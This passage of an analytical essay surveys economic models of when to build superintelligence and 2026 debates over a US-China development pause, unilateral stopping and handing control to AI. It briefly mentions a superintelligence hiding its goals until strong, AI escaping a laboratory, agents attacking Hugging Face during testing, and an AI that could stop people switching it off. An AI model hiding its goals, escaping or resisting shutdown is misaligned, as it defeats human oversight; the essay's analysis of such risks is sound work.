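Building now is still worth −120. It is the better option only when *q* is above 192/412, or about 0.47, and even then both options have negative expected value. The threshold depends on the assumptions.

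| Assumption | Value of waiting | Building now wins when |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 72 − 412*q* | *q* is above 0.47 |
| Waiting teaches nothing | −340*q* | *q* is above 0.35 |
| The rival's success is worth nothing to anyone else | 72 − 472*q* | *q* is above 0.41 |
| The rival is as careful as the first builder | 72 − 192*q* | Never |

If people learn nothing by waiting, they face the same bet afterwards with a smaller prize, so they would still refuse to build. Waiting is then worth exactly as much as never building, provided there is no rival. If there is a rival, waiting only exposes people to the rival's machine, so a smaller chance of being overtaken is enough to justify building first.

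The last row is the most important for arguments about a race with China. In this example, fear of a rival justifies building now only if the rival is more careless. But each side can easily believe the other is more careless, and if each starts early because it expects the other to, they make the outcome they feared more likely. An inspection agreement that lowered *q* from 0.6 to 0.3 would make waiting the best choice again, even if neither side became more careful.

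The example also assumes that the first machine stops the rival from building, or makes the rival's machine harmless. If the rival would still build a dangerous machine, building now would only add a second danger.

### Adopting a little at a time

In "Regulating Transformative Technologies" (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled a society that can adopt a powerful technology gradually, one industry after another. Each industry that adopts it becomes more productive. But the technology may cause a disaster, and afterwards some of those industries can't return to their old methods. A bank that had dismissed everyone who knew how to assess a loan, for example, would struggle to replace them in a crisis.

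In the model, people do not know at first how dangerous the technology is, but they grow more confident that it is safe as time passes without a disaster. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, and a dangerous technology would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster in any given year. After ten years without a disaster, they should put the chance that it is dangerous at about 8%. The best plan is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first and usually to speed up later.

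Acemoglu and Lensman also found that society should sometimes adopt a technology more slowly if its power grows faster. This happens when the possible damage is large and increases with the technology's power, because people then have more to lose. Companies left to themselves adopt too fast if other people bear part of the damage. A single rule for every industry, such as a tax on using AI, helps but is generally not enough, because a disaster would do more harm in some industries than in others.

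Gradual adoption, like resilience, suits harms that a society can survive, such as a failure of automated lending. Ten years without an incident would be weak evidence that a superintelligence was safe, because a dangerous one might hide its goals until it was strong enough to act on them.

### Wealth against survival

In the example with the rival, a failure was ten times as bad as a success was good, but that ratio was invented. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, tried to base the comparison on how people already trade money against the risk of dying. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. *American Economic Review: Insights* published a later version in 2024.

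In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries some risk of human extinction. People can switch the AI off whenever they like and keep their new wealth. Let *g* be the growth rate, *δ* the yearly risk, and *v* the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. One more year of AI adds *g* to consumption and costs *δ* × *v* in expected lost life. People should therefore keep going only while:

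*v* < *g* / *δ*

If the risk is 2% a year, *g* / *δ* is 5. Since *v* is already 6, people should never start. If the risk is 1% a year, *g* / *δ* is 10, so they should continue until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption. Jones admits that he made up both risk figures, and the small difference between them determines whether people should continue for a long time or never start.

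With a risk of 1%, when to stop depends on how quickly the well-being gained from an extra dollar falls as people get richer. Jones measures this with a number called *γ* (gamma). When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the previous one.

| *γ* | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
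|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The difference is so large because well-being has a ceiling when *γ* is above 1. With present consumption set at 1 and *γ* at 2, Jones's formula for well-being is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. Well-being is now 6 and could never exceed 7, even with infinite wealth. People should not risk losing the 6 to gain at most 1 more unless the danger is small.

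Jones's second model tests this with a machine that would make everyone infinitely rich at once but carries a one-time risk of killing everybody. If people would otherwise stay as rich as they are now, they should accept a risk of up to about 14% when *γ* is 2. But the economy would grow by 2% a year without the machine, which lowers the limit to about 7%, or to 2.6% when *γ* is 3.

The same reasoning implies that richer people should accept less risk. When *γ* is 2, a person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years' consumption and would accept even the 2% yearly risk. A person who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years' consumption and would refuse the 1% risk. By this rule, billionaires should be the most cautious people, so those who build AI as fast as they can must have other motives or different beliefs about the risk.

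### Longer lives

Jones finds a much higher risk acceptable if AI also helps people live longer. Suppose it raises growth to 10% a year and halves death rates, which would increase life expectancy in his model from 100 years to 200. The highest acceptable one-time risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% when *γ* is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when *γ* is 3. The increase is so large because extra money is worth less the more people have, while in the model a second century of life contains as many good days as the first.

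If AI only makes people infinitely rich, giving more weight to later generations lowers the acceptable risk of extinction, from 7% to about 3% when *γ* is 2, because extinction would destroy more. If AI also halves death rates, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because Jones adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live, and longer lives benefit every later generation. In his simpler example, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. The population doubles, so someone who wants the largest total well-being would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it.

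Many people will see this as a reason to distrust the total, not to take the risk. Jones points out that he treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying either way. But in the second case 90% of people survive and can have children, so someone who cares about humanity continuing would much prefer it.

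The size of the effect also depends on assuming that only superintelligence can provide the medicine. If more limited machines would halve death rates anyway, a superintelligence would add only wealth. Jones's formula for infinite wealth then gives a limit of about 6% when *γ* is 2, instead of about 30%. People who expect narrow medical AI to succeed should therefore be much less willing to risk building a superintelligence.

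Jones left out the possibility that a delay could make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include it. His first program searched only part of the range of pause lengths, so it could miss the best one. When he corrected it in August 2025, he found cases in which some pause was better than none.

### Whose risk counts

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, compared the danger of launching a superintelligence with the danger of waiting. In this model, people should wait as long as another year of safety research reduces the launch risk by more than the risk they face from other dangers that year.

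Suppose the launch risk is 5% and researchers cut it by a tenth each year, so the first year removes half a percentage point. If everything else has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, people should wait about fifteen years, until the launch risk is near 1% and another year would remove only a tenth of a point. Someone who cares only about their own survival and has a 2.5% chance of dying in any year should want to launch now, because waiting adds more risk than it removes. Binder noted that selfish actors should be willing to take greater risks, and was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble even for humanity as a whole.

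### Bostrom's surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) counts only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom's earlier "Astronomical Waste" favoured very long delays because it counted everyone who might live later. Leaving those people out largely reverses the result.

Bostrom compares rapid development to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, while its opponents often compare it to Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and the chances add up. The operation could kill the patient at once, but success would bring many healthy years. The patient may also do well to wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's view, both building and not building are dangerous, because everybody now alive will eventually die unless medicine changes a great deal.

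He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. A friendly superintelligence might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in a year is about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that launching the machine kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

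These figures are the levels of risk at which life expectancy breaks even, and a sensible person could still refuse them. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die on the spot. The calculation also compares launching now only with never launching, which leaves out the option of waiting for the machine to become safer.

### The best date to launch

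To find the best date, take the yearly chance of death before launch, *m*₀ (1/40), and after a success, *m*₁ (1/1,400). Researchers reduce the launch risk, *p*, at a rate *r* each year. Another year of waiting has three effects on a person's expected years of life:

- The launch becomes safer, which adds *r* × *p* / *m*₁.
- The person gets to live the year itself, which adds 1.
- The person may die before the launch and miss the long life, which subtracts *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) / *m*₁.

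The best time to launch is when the gains have shrunk to the size of the loss. Setting them equal gives the risk at which to stop waiting:

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If researchers cut the risk by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and *p* is about 19%. At that level of risk, waiting another year would add roughly 28 expected years and take away the same number. People who start with a risk of 20% should wait eight months, and people who start at 50% should wait just over nine years.

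Discounting means giving a year of life less weight the further away it is. It adds the discount rate to the denominator, so people should wait for a lower risk than they would without discounting. The table uses a rate of 3% a year.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Launch once risk is below, with discounting | Wait if risk starts at 50%, with discounting |
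|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | 44% | For ever |
| 1% | 69% | None | 37% | 29 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 15% | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.2% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Discounting matters most when research is slow, because the benefits of an early launch are centuries away, while a failed launch would kill people now. Without discounting, the longest wait in the table comes with moderate progress, because very fast research is soon finished and very slow research barely makes up for the deaths that happen in the meantime.

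Bostrom then assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, which shortens the longest waits found with discounting. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the wait drops from 11.3 years to 6.7. Adding some risk aversion raises it to 8.4 years, when people would launch at a risk of about 21%.

### Hurrying first and pausing later

In a more detailed version, researchers learn fastest once they have the finished machine to study. They cut the risk by 70% a year for the first few months, then by 25% a year for a year, and more slowly after that. The best pause usually comes just before general use and lasts from a few months to a few years. If developers would need five years to build the machine, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year while they build it, they should pause for 1.3 years once it is finished. If they can also work faster,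 they should go straight to the machine and launch 3.7 years earlier than by default. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice depends heavily on the assumed rates of progress during the burst. Like Amodei's case against pausing in 2023, it doesn't establish which model is strong enough to stop at. It also assumes that a machine is safe to study while nobody outside can use it, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time. A superintelligence that escaped from the laboratory would cause the disaster before the pause had done any good.

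Bostrom adds a version in which nobody knows how dangerous the finished machine is, and developers test it as they improve it. Developers should then launch early if the machine keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which applies Arrow and Fisher's point about keeping a choice open. In one scenario the tests bring the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2, because developers no longer hold back machines that were fairly safe all along. In another they delay it from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. The improvement is small partly because he assumed weak tests, which usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

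He does not claim that his models support any particular policy. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, and one with an exemption for national security may shift the work to the armed forces. He also worries that a short pause could become a permanent ban.

### The critics

Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead*, called the accelerationism he saw in the paper "abhorrent", and thezvi, in *AI #156 Part 2*, titled an item about the paper "A Very Bad Paper". The more detailed criticisms appeared in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the discussion forum LessWrong, where Bostrom answered many of them.

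Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, objected most strongly to leaving out future generations. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Suppose a medieval king believes that an alchemist's experiment has a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing them all. The expected lifespan is 70 years, compared with 40 without the experiment, so by this reasoning he should go ahead, even though probably nobody would be alive today if he had.

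Bostrom replied that he does not regard this as the correct view all things considered. He wanted to work out one part of morality at a time, and thought that governments pay little attention to people who might live thousands of years from now. That is a fair defence of the exercise. But as Jan Kulveit pointed out, existing people also care whether humanity continues, so leaving out future generations leaves out some of what people now alive want. He added that people want their children to be happy and may want to live in a world they can understand.

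A little concern for later generations makes the best launch date much later. One reader reran the simplest model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of those generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rose from eight months to eleven years. The risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%, and life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008.

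The comparison with surgery also hides the problem of consent. A heart patient decides for himself, but building these machines would affect everyone on earth, including those who refused. Kulveit complained that the paper in effect lets a planner decide for the patient. Bostrom answered that an adviser can set out the choices without making the decision, and that the real decision will probably come from a process that is far from ideal anyway.

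That does not remove the conflict between patients. If researchers cut the risk by a tenth each year, then by the formula without discounting, an 80-year-old with eight years left should launch when the risk is 54%, while a 20-year-old with sixty years left should wait until it is 13%. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people have reason to want an earlier launch, and that giving priority to the worst off would bring the date forward. But a young person could reasonably ask why someone else's illness entitles anybody to risk her life.

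Other routes to a longer life would also favour waiting. Some readers mentioned cryonics (preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later), and others ordinary research on ageing. If research on ageing doubled the time people have left to 80 years, the risk at which to launch would fall from 19% to 10%. If it gave everybody the full 1,400 years, superintelligence would add nothing to life expectancy, and only a better quality of life could justify any risk. Bostrom agrees that progress on ageing would justify longer waits. He models a large fall in death rates, but does not estimate how likely one is without superintelligence. He thinks that the social obstacles to cryonics are formidable and that research on ageing has been slow.

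His calculation also assumes that everyone shares in the success. If only one person in ten got the 1,400 years and the rest lived as they do now, average life expectancy after a success would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 77%. The other nine would gain nothing, so no risk would be worth taking for them. Some readers feared outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled the machine, which the model can't include because it treats death as the worst result.

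### What drives each answer

The models disagree mainly because their makers put in different things.

| Model | Inputs that matter most | Favours waiting or stopping | Favours building sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option value with a rival | What people learn by waiting; how likely and how careless the rival is | Good tests, and a rival who is far behind or equally careful | Poor tests, and a careless rival who is close |
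| Gradual adoption | How much damage people could undo | Large and lasting damage | Mistakes that people can reverse |
| Wealth against survival | The risk; how fast extra wealth loses its value; longer lives | Wealth that soon loses its value | Medicine that only a superintelligence could provide |
| Lifespan of people now alive | Years of life gained; the speed of safety research; discounting; who counts | Moderate progress on safety, or concern for later generations | A low risk, or research that barely reduces a risk still below break-even |

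Evidence could narrow the estimates of some of these inputs. Inspectors could estimate how close a rival is, and testers can plant a fault in a model and see how often their colleagues find it. Nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe, though Bostrom's dates depend heavily on that rate. How much to count people who have not been born is a question of value, and a slight change in the answer moved one of his dates by ten years.

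## 2026: a negotiated plan, unilateral stopping and handing control to AI

Such models cannot determine the right year, but in July 2026 a group of forecasters, the AI Futures Project, chose 2040. Their year-by-year scenario, *AI 2040*, has the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until then. Its six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, call the proposal Plan A. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that the race between companies would end either in extinction or in a few people holding power permanently. Plan A describes what they think should happen instead.

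The AI Futures Project recommends the agreement but does not expect governments to adopt it. It tries to predict what would follow if they did. According to its launch post, in its scenario superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the agreement.

### The agreement between the United States and China

Plan A predicts that AI companies will probably build machines smarter than people within one to ten years. It expects the leading company to be only slightly ahead and not to slow down by itself, and it doubts that people would stay in control. Even if a company did align its machines, a handful of people would command the world's only superintelligences for some months and could use them to take over. To prevent both outcomes, the plan would have everyone slow down together while dozens of companies around the world catch up, so that nobody holds such power alone.

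Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text used in the scenario, explains the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The authors deliberately made the American president wise, but they tried to have China act in its own interest. They think China would plausibly sign because it has similar fears about AI and is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

Neither country trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. It deals with the chips in three steps:

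1. The few companies that design or make advanced AI chips sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check.
2. The two governments find the chips already in use. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and sales records lead to many of the others.
3. Owners move the chips to licensed data centres, which the authors call whitesites, where each country's auditors can see what the other is doing.

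The monitoring equipment for the whitesites does not exist yet and would take one or two years to prepare. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", named after the nuclear doctrine in which neither side attacks because the other could still hit back. A country that broke the agreement would expect to lose its data centres. This gives both sides a strong reason to comply, but a false alarm could also lead to an attack.

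The authors estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If China had two million advanced chips, it could therefore hide 30,000. That many H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, in about ten days. But leading companies use far more computing power than that, and the authors calculate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement. They put its chance of winning below 10%, according to a passage that a reader quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog.

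The reader objected that China would gain from the agreement even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would slow America down. This is true, and is partly why the authors expect China to sign. America would give up its lead in exchange for more time. As with a halt by America alone, whether this is a good trade depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

### Publishing all the research

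Even if inspectors know where the chips are, they also need to know which experiments are dangerous. The plan therefore includes total research transparency, which Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls its "beating heart". Roughly, everyone could see anything that one AI researcher can see, such as training code or the design of a model, and could run any experiment that one researcher can run. If a Chinese laboratory found that a new training method made models deceptive, American researchers could repeat the experiment within days, and the two governments could agree to ban the method.

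This is almost the opposite of what Bill Joy wanted, and it has a similar critic. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader argued that free publication has driven most progress in AI, as when Google's researchers published the design on which OpenAI and Anthropic later built their models. The reader argued that controlling giant data centres would no longer help if somebody published a method efficient enough to build a superintelligence on modest hardware. The reader would let only researchers with a security clearance learn advanced methods and would make passing them on a serious crime, much as the United States has restricted knowledge of military radar since the Second World War.

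One reply was that the plan does include significant attempts to slow the search for better methods. Another was that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant pointed out that if governments shared secrets only with each other, Washington and Beijing could both know a very efficient method, and each could then run a superintelligence in secret without the other being able to check.

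I think the critic is right that openness helps anyone with hidden chips, who would get the whole world's research without having to do it themselves. But openness also lets thousands of outsiders look for dangers that a company might miss or conceal. Which effect is larger depends on how much someone could do with a few thousand chips, which nobody knows in advance.

A contributor to the project proposed a variation in which governments restrict the supply of chips but let methods improve. He thought this might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. This plan would need less control over what researchers say to each other, but the world would have fewer machines to do useful work in the meantime.

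### The schedule to 2040

The table follows the account in ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese report on the scenario.

| Period | AI development | What happens in society |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Companies stop developing new models and keep running existing ones | The United States and China sign the agreement |
| By 2030 | An international consortium takes over supervision | Most countries join |
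| 2030–2035 | AI improves up to the level of the best human experts | By 2035 AI and robots do about 85% of the work |
| 2035–2039 | The limit stays while researchers learn to train honest, altruistic AI and to check that they have succeeded | People live largely on a dividend from the state |
| From 2040 | The limit rises, and trusted AI systems check each new generation | People transfer control of infrastructure and the armed forces to AI, provided it has proved safe |

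A longer wait would give researchers more time, but Alexander lists several reasons why the authors do not want one. The first is that agreements break down. Russia suspended the New START treaty on nuclear weapons in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. The hidden chips also become more dangerous the longer a secret project has to use them, and limits on computing power become harder to enforce as chips and methods improve.

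Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that even the agreement's proposers see a 48% chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, the agreement would have about a 49% chance of lasting intact from 2029 to 2040. If it collapsed in 2037, the world would have gained eight years of research, but there would also be far more chips and robots to race with.

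One alternative in the scenario, Plan S, stops development for much longer, perhaps by dismantling chip factories. One of the scenario's authors called it a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. One weakness is that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would give its owner little advantage in a world full of data centres, could give a large one if those data centres were gone.

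Some supporters of a long halt would use the time to make people more intelligent, as Vinge once hoped, and then let those people decide what to build. The author doubted that this would be enough. More intelligent people might build superintelligence faster, and raising the whole population's intelligence would probably take at least two generations, far longer than the agreement is likely to hold.

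### The economic objection

Plan A slows AI research but not the economy. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe an economy that roughly doubles every year. In their account, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, and every American receives a dividend of about $1 million in 2035.

In *Superintelligence soon*, James Pethokoukis (2026), who writes a newsletter in favour of faster growth, finds the economic argument weak even if the reader accepts the technological one. He also proposes a rule, adapted from a legal maxim about lying witnesses, that if a key premise of such a scenario is plainly absurd, readers may treat the rest as absurd too.

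The figures are extreme. A dividend of $1 million for each of about 340 million Americans comes to $340 trillion a year, more than eleven times what the American economy produced in 2025. If that output doubled every year, it would reach $340 trillion in under four years, but China's economy took about seven years to double during one of the fastest long booms on record. Robots might build factories quickly, but they would still have to wait for mines, power lines and planning permission.

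But his rule is too strict, because a forecaster who is wrong about growth may still be right about inspections, whereas a witness who lies about one thing has shown a willingness to lie about others. The agreement on chips would work the same way if the economy grew by 5% a year. Kokotajlo had earlier told Semafor's *View* that the authors were "not exactly de-growthers", which addresses the complaint that they want to hold the economy back but not the complaint that their forecast is unbelievable.

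Slow growth would also make the agreement harder to keep. People would find it easier to wait for superintelligence if expert-level machines were already making them rich and curing their diseases. If the money came slowly, voters who had lost their jobs would have little to live on, and governments would be under more pressure to break the agreement. But if growth was slow because businesses were slow to adopt AI, fewer voters would have lost their jobs.

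### The chance of adoption

Friedman's main objection is that the authors say they wrote a scenario to test their policy, but they assume the political change it depends on. Semafor similarly compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders put aside greed and personal interest. In reality, by December 2026 the two governments had agreed only to set up a safety channel and hold talks.

A reader of the launch post pointed out that the scenario also doesn't consider that American politicians might take over the AI companies if they came to believe superintelligence was near and extremely dangerous. A takeover could make an agreement easier to enforce, because the government would own what it had promised to limit. But it would also give the president a great deal of power, which Plan A is supposed to prevent.

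*Plan A* (Larsen 2026) does not claim that success is likely. According to Friedman, its authors individually give the plan a 3 to 15% chance of happening. One of them asks other people to write competing scenarios in equal detail, because an abstract plan can hide its contradictions. Friedman's criticism shows that a detailed story can hide a weak assumption too, but readers can at least find the assumption and argue about it, which they can't do with a promise to be responsible.

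### Stopping alone

If the preferred plan has perhaps one chance in ten, its supporters have to decide how to behave in the meantime. In the autumn of 2026 Alexander published "Against SURA". SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and he used it for the view that:

- an AI company that takes alignment seriously must stop, even if its rivals will carry on;
- employees who take it seriously should resign, whether they work on safety or on making models more capable;
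- a country that takes it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if other countries will not.

The Sanders and Casar bill comes close to the last of these, though it also aims at a treaty.

Alexander supports a worldwide pause. He calls any plan that works towards one "Plan A" and what happens without one "Plan C". A worldwide pause needs public pressure, well-informed politicians and equipment for inspections. Without a pause, survival depends on whether the people who build superintelligence care about alignment and are good at it. Alexander hopes they could get by with a series of imperfect methods until the machines can be trusted to do the research. If everyone who worries about alignment resigns, only people who do not will be left to build superintelligence. He therefore wants people to campaign for a pause while preparing for the possibility that there will not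 be one.

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that uncertainty is a good reason to prepare for both, and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but he disagrees about what stopping would do. He thinks the fallback might well suffer if everyone concerned about safety left the industry, but that one more resignation would not have the same effect. A researcher who resigns publicly can alarm politicians and journalists, as Jacob Coxon did in September, and may also make the remaining companies more careful. Mowshowitz also rejects Alexander's suggestion that people worried about AI have agreed on SURA. He thinks few of them hold a strict version, with no plan for what to do if the race continues.

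They also disagree about whether AI systems are likely to be virtuous. By Mowshowitz's account, Alexander expects systems to pick up some human virtue by learning to imitate people. Mowshowitz thinks this is badly misleading, because a system that learns to imitate human writing learns to imitate cruel people as well as kind ones, and later training may reward it for something else.

### An example with numbers

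A small calculation shows why they reach different conclusions. Let *a* be the chance that countries adopt Plan A, *s* the chance that humanity survives if they do, and *f* the chance that it survives if they do not. The total chance of survival is:

*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

Suppose, using invented figures, that *s* is 90%. Suppose also that stopping unilaterally raises the chance of adoption from 10% to 15%, because it makes the danger more believable, but reduces the chance of surviving without a deal by a tenth.

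| Strategy | Chance of adoption | Survival without Plan A | Total survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good fallback: keep working | 10% | 50% | 54% |
| Good fallback: stop unilaterally | 15% | 45% | 52% |
| Poor fallback: keep working | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Poor fallback: stop unilaterally | 15% | 9% | 21% |

Stopping helps in one case and does harm in the other. With these figures, it changes the total by 0.045 − 0.135 × *f*, which is zero when *f* is one third. People who think humanity has more than a one-in-three chance of surviving without a deal should therefore keep working, and those who think the chance is lower should stop. If Plan A itself offered only a 70% chance of survival, perhaps because the agreement might collapse before 2040, the threshold would fall to about 26%.

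Alexander is well above the line. He puts the overall chance of doom at 25%, which implies about 73% survival without a deal if the other figures in the example are right. He told Oliver Habryka that a really good version of the fallback would work more than 90% of the time. Habryka found it wild to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Mowshowitz is unsure, but he sees several ways to reach a 90% chance of doom without a deal. For example, companies might carry out a workable method badly, or align their machines and then use them in a way that ruins everything. Someone who accepts the 90% figure should prefer to stop.

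The effects of stopping are just as uncertain as the fallback. If stopping did no harm to a fallback with a 50% chance of survival, the total chance of survival would rise from 54% to 56%. If stopping still harmed the fallback, and also made campaigners look extreme and lowered the chance of adoption to 8%, the total would fall to 49%.

One person's decision changes these numbers very little, so whether to resign depends on the ratio between its two effects. In the case with the good fallback, a resignation does more good than harm if it raises the chance of adoption by at least 2.25 times as much as it lowers survival without a deal. An engineer who makes models more capable may easily pass this test, because leaving could slow the race and might not harm the fallback at all. A researcher who is good at catching deceptive models has a much stronger reason to stay. Advice to resign "regardless"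 of one's role ignores this difference, which is a fair objection to SURA as Alexander defines it.

### The moral objection

Some people would refuse to build such a machine however the benefits and harms added up. Mowshowitz calls it "deontologically evil" to build something that might kill everyone. Deontology is the view that some actions are wrong in themselves, even when they would lead to a better result. On this view, a doctor may not kill a healthy patient even if the organs would save five others.

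An engineer may answer that if he resigns, somebody worse will take the job. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, opposes chemical weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job, and if he refuses, it will go to someone more enthusiastic about the work. A simple count of consequences favours accepting, but Williams thought this left out George's responsibility for what he himself does. Mowshowitz rejects the engineer's answer completely, because almost anyone could use it to excuse almost anything.

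Alexander compared working at an AI company with using its products, because customers also help fund the race. Mowshowitz thinks the comparison fails because a customer who asks a chatbot to correct an essay contributes very little, while an engineer on the project is trying to make the dangerous thing work.

The objection applies most strongly to the people who design and train the most capable models. It is weaker against a researcher who only tests them for faults, and it does not settle what a government should do. A government that stops is not building anything, but it still has a duty to protect its citizens from a rival that continues. Many deontologists would also allow an otherwise wrong act to prevent a catastrophe. Mowshowitz, who is not a deontologist, accepts that someone might decide to go ahead after weighing everything, but he wants that person to admit what they are doing.

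### Handing over control

Plan A ends with people giving machines control of infrastructure and armies. In *Handing over humanity* (November 2026), the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo calls this scenario the most concrete account of a handover. Someone who builds AI at a large company told her that a superintelligence would rule people permanently. He did not prefer this, but he saw no other possibility once the machine existed, and he thought it was better than everyone dying.

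Teslo asks how anyone could know that such a machine was benevolent, and where most of humanity would give its consent. She also finds it hard to see what democracy would mean if voters no longer controlled anything, or how people would stay useful to each other. She thinks the promised utopia looks much closer to a dystopia.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, estimates that 30 to 40% of people in AI safety outside the companies hold some version of this view, and that the share is higher among those in core jobs inside the companies. Her estimate is an impression from conversations, not a survey result. It includes both people who welcome a handover and people who are resigned to one, like the man she quotes.

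In October, Alexander defended the idea in "Against Against Handover". He distinguished it from successionism because supporters of a handover put human interests first and think aligned machines might serve those interests best. The distinction is fair, since people can let someone else make decisions for them without wanting to be replaced. But unlike a patient who lets a surgeon make decisions during an operation, people who hand control to AI may be unable to take it back or choose a different system later.

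### Five versions of a handover

Alexander named his five versions Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The names suggest quite different amounts of power. In twentieth-century Turkey, army officers who saw themselves as guardians of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic removed several elected governments and later returned power to civilians. A Kemalist AI would presumably leave ordinary politics to people and step in when they threatened the constitution. A president holds an office with known powers. A parliament would divide control among several machines, which might restrain each other or unite against people. Political philosophers use "night-watchman state" for a government that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud.

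A machine with any of these jobs would need enough power to defeat anyone who tried to stop it. An AI night watchman that could prevent every war could also prevent people from switching it off. The limits on its role would then hold only if it chose to respect them, as with Goertzel's AI Nanny.

The last version has no such limits. Alexander writes that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". A serious argument for this is that people's detailed instructions might contain mistakes, as Midas's wish did, which a machine that understood what people valued could avoid. If people valued governing themselves, a fully aligned machine would know that and could leave most decisions to them.

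The argument depends almost entirely on the word "fully". If people wrongly concluded that the machine was aligned, they could not take the power back. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person may not sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. A generation that handed over control permanently would also be giving up the freedom of people not yet born. A ten-year handover would be easier to defend if the machine could not stop people from ending it, but nobody knows how to build such a safeguard against a superintelligence.

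### Amodei and Leike

Axios reported that a common view inside Anthropic is that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei denied that he held this view. In a reply quoted by thezvi, he wrote that people have claimed for thousands of years that an autocrat decides faster and better than a democracy. He doubts this, but says that even if it is true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination, and that the same applies to government by AI.

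Amodei also distinguished between handing government over to AI and handing it a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He favours handing over many such tasks but wants limits on some, such as AI building its own successors. Anthropic had said in early November that it did not expect that Claude could safely build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision.

Mowshowitz confirms that the denial matches Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to contrary evidence he could find was a slide in a 2023 company presentation that Amodei did not give. Parekh is less certain and considers Amodei's position ambiguous, partly because Amodei once named the Culture as the closest picture of a good future. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent machines run a rich civilisation in which people live well, but liking that picture is weak evidence that Amodei plans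 to bring it about. Tom Brown, another founder of Anthropic, spoke in 2025 of expecting a "handoff", so opinions inside the company may differ.

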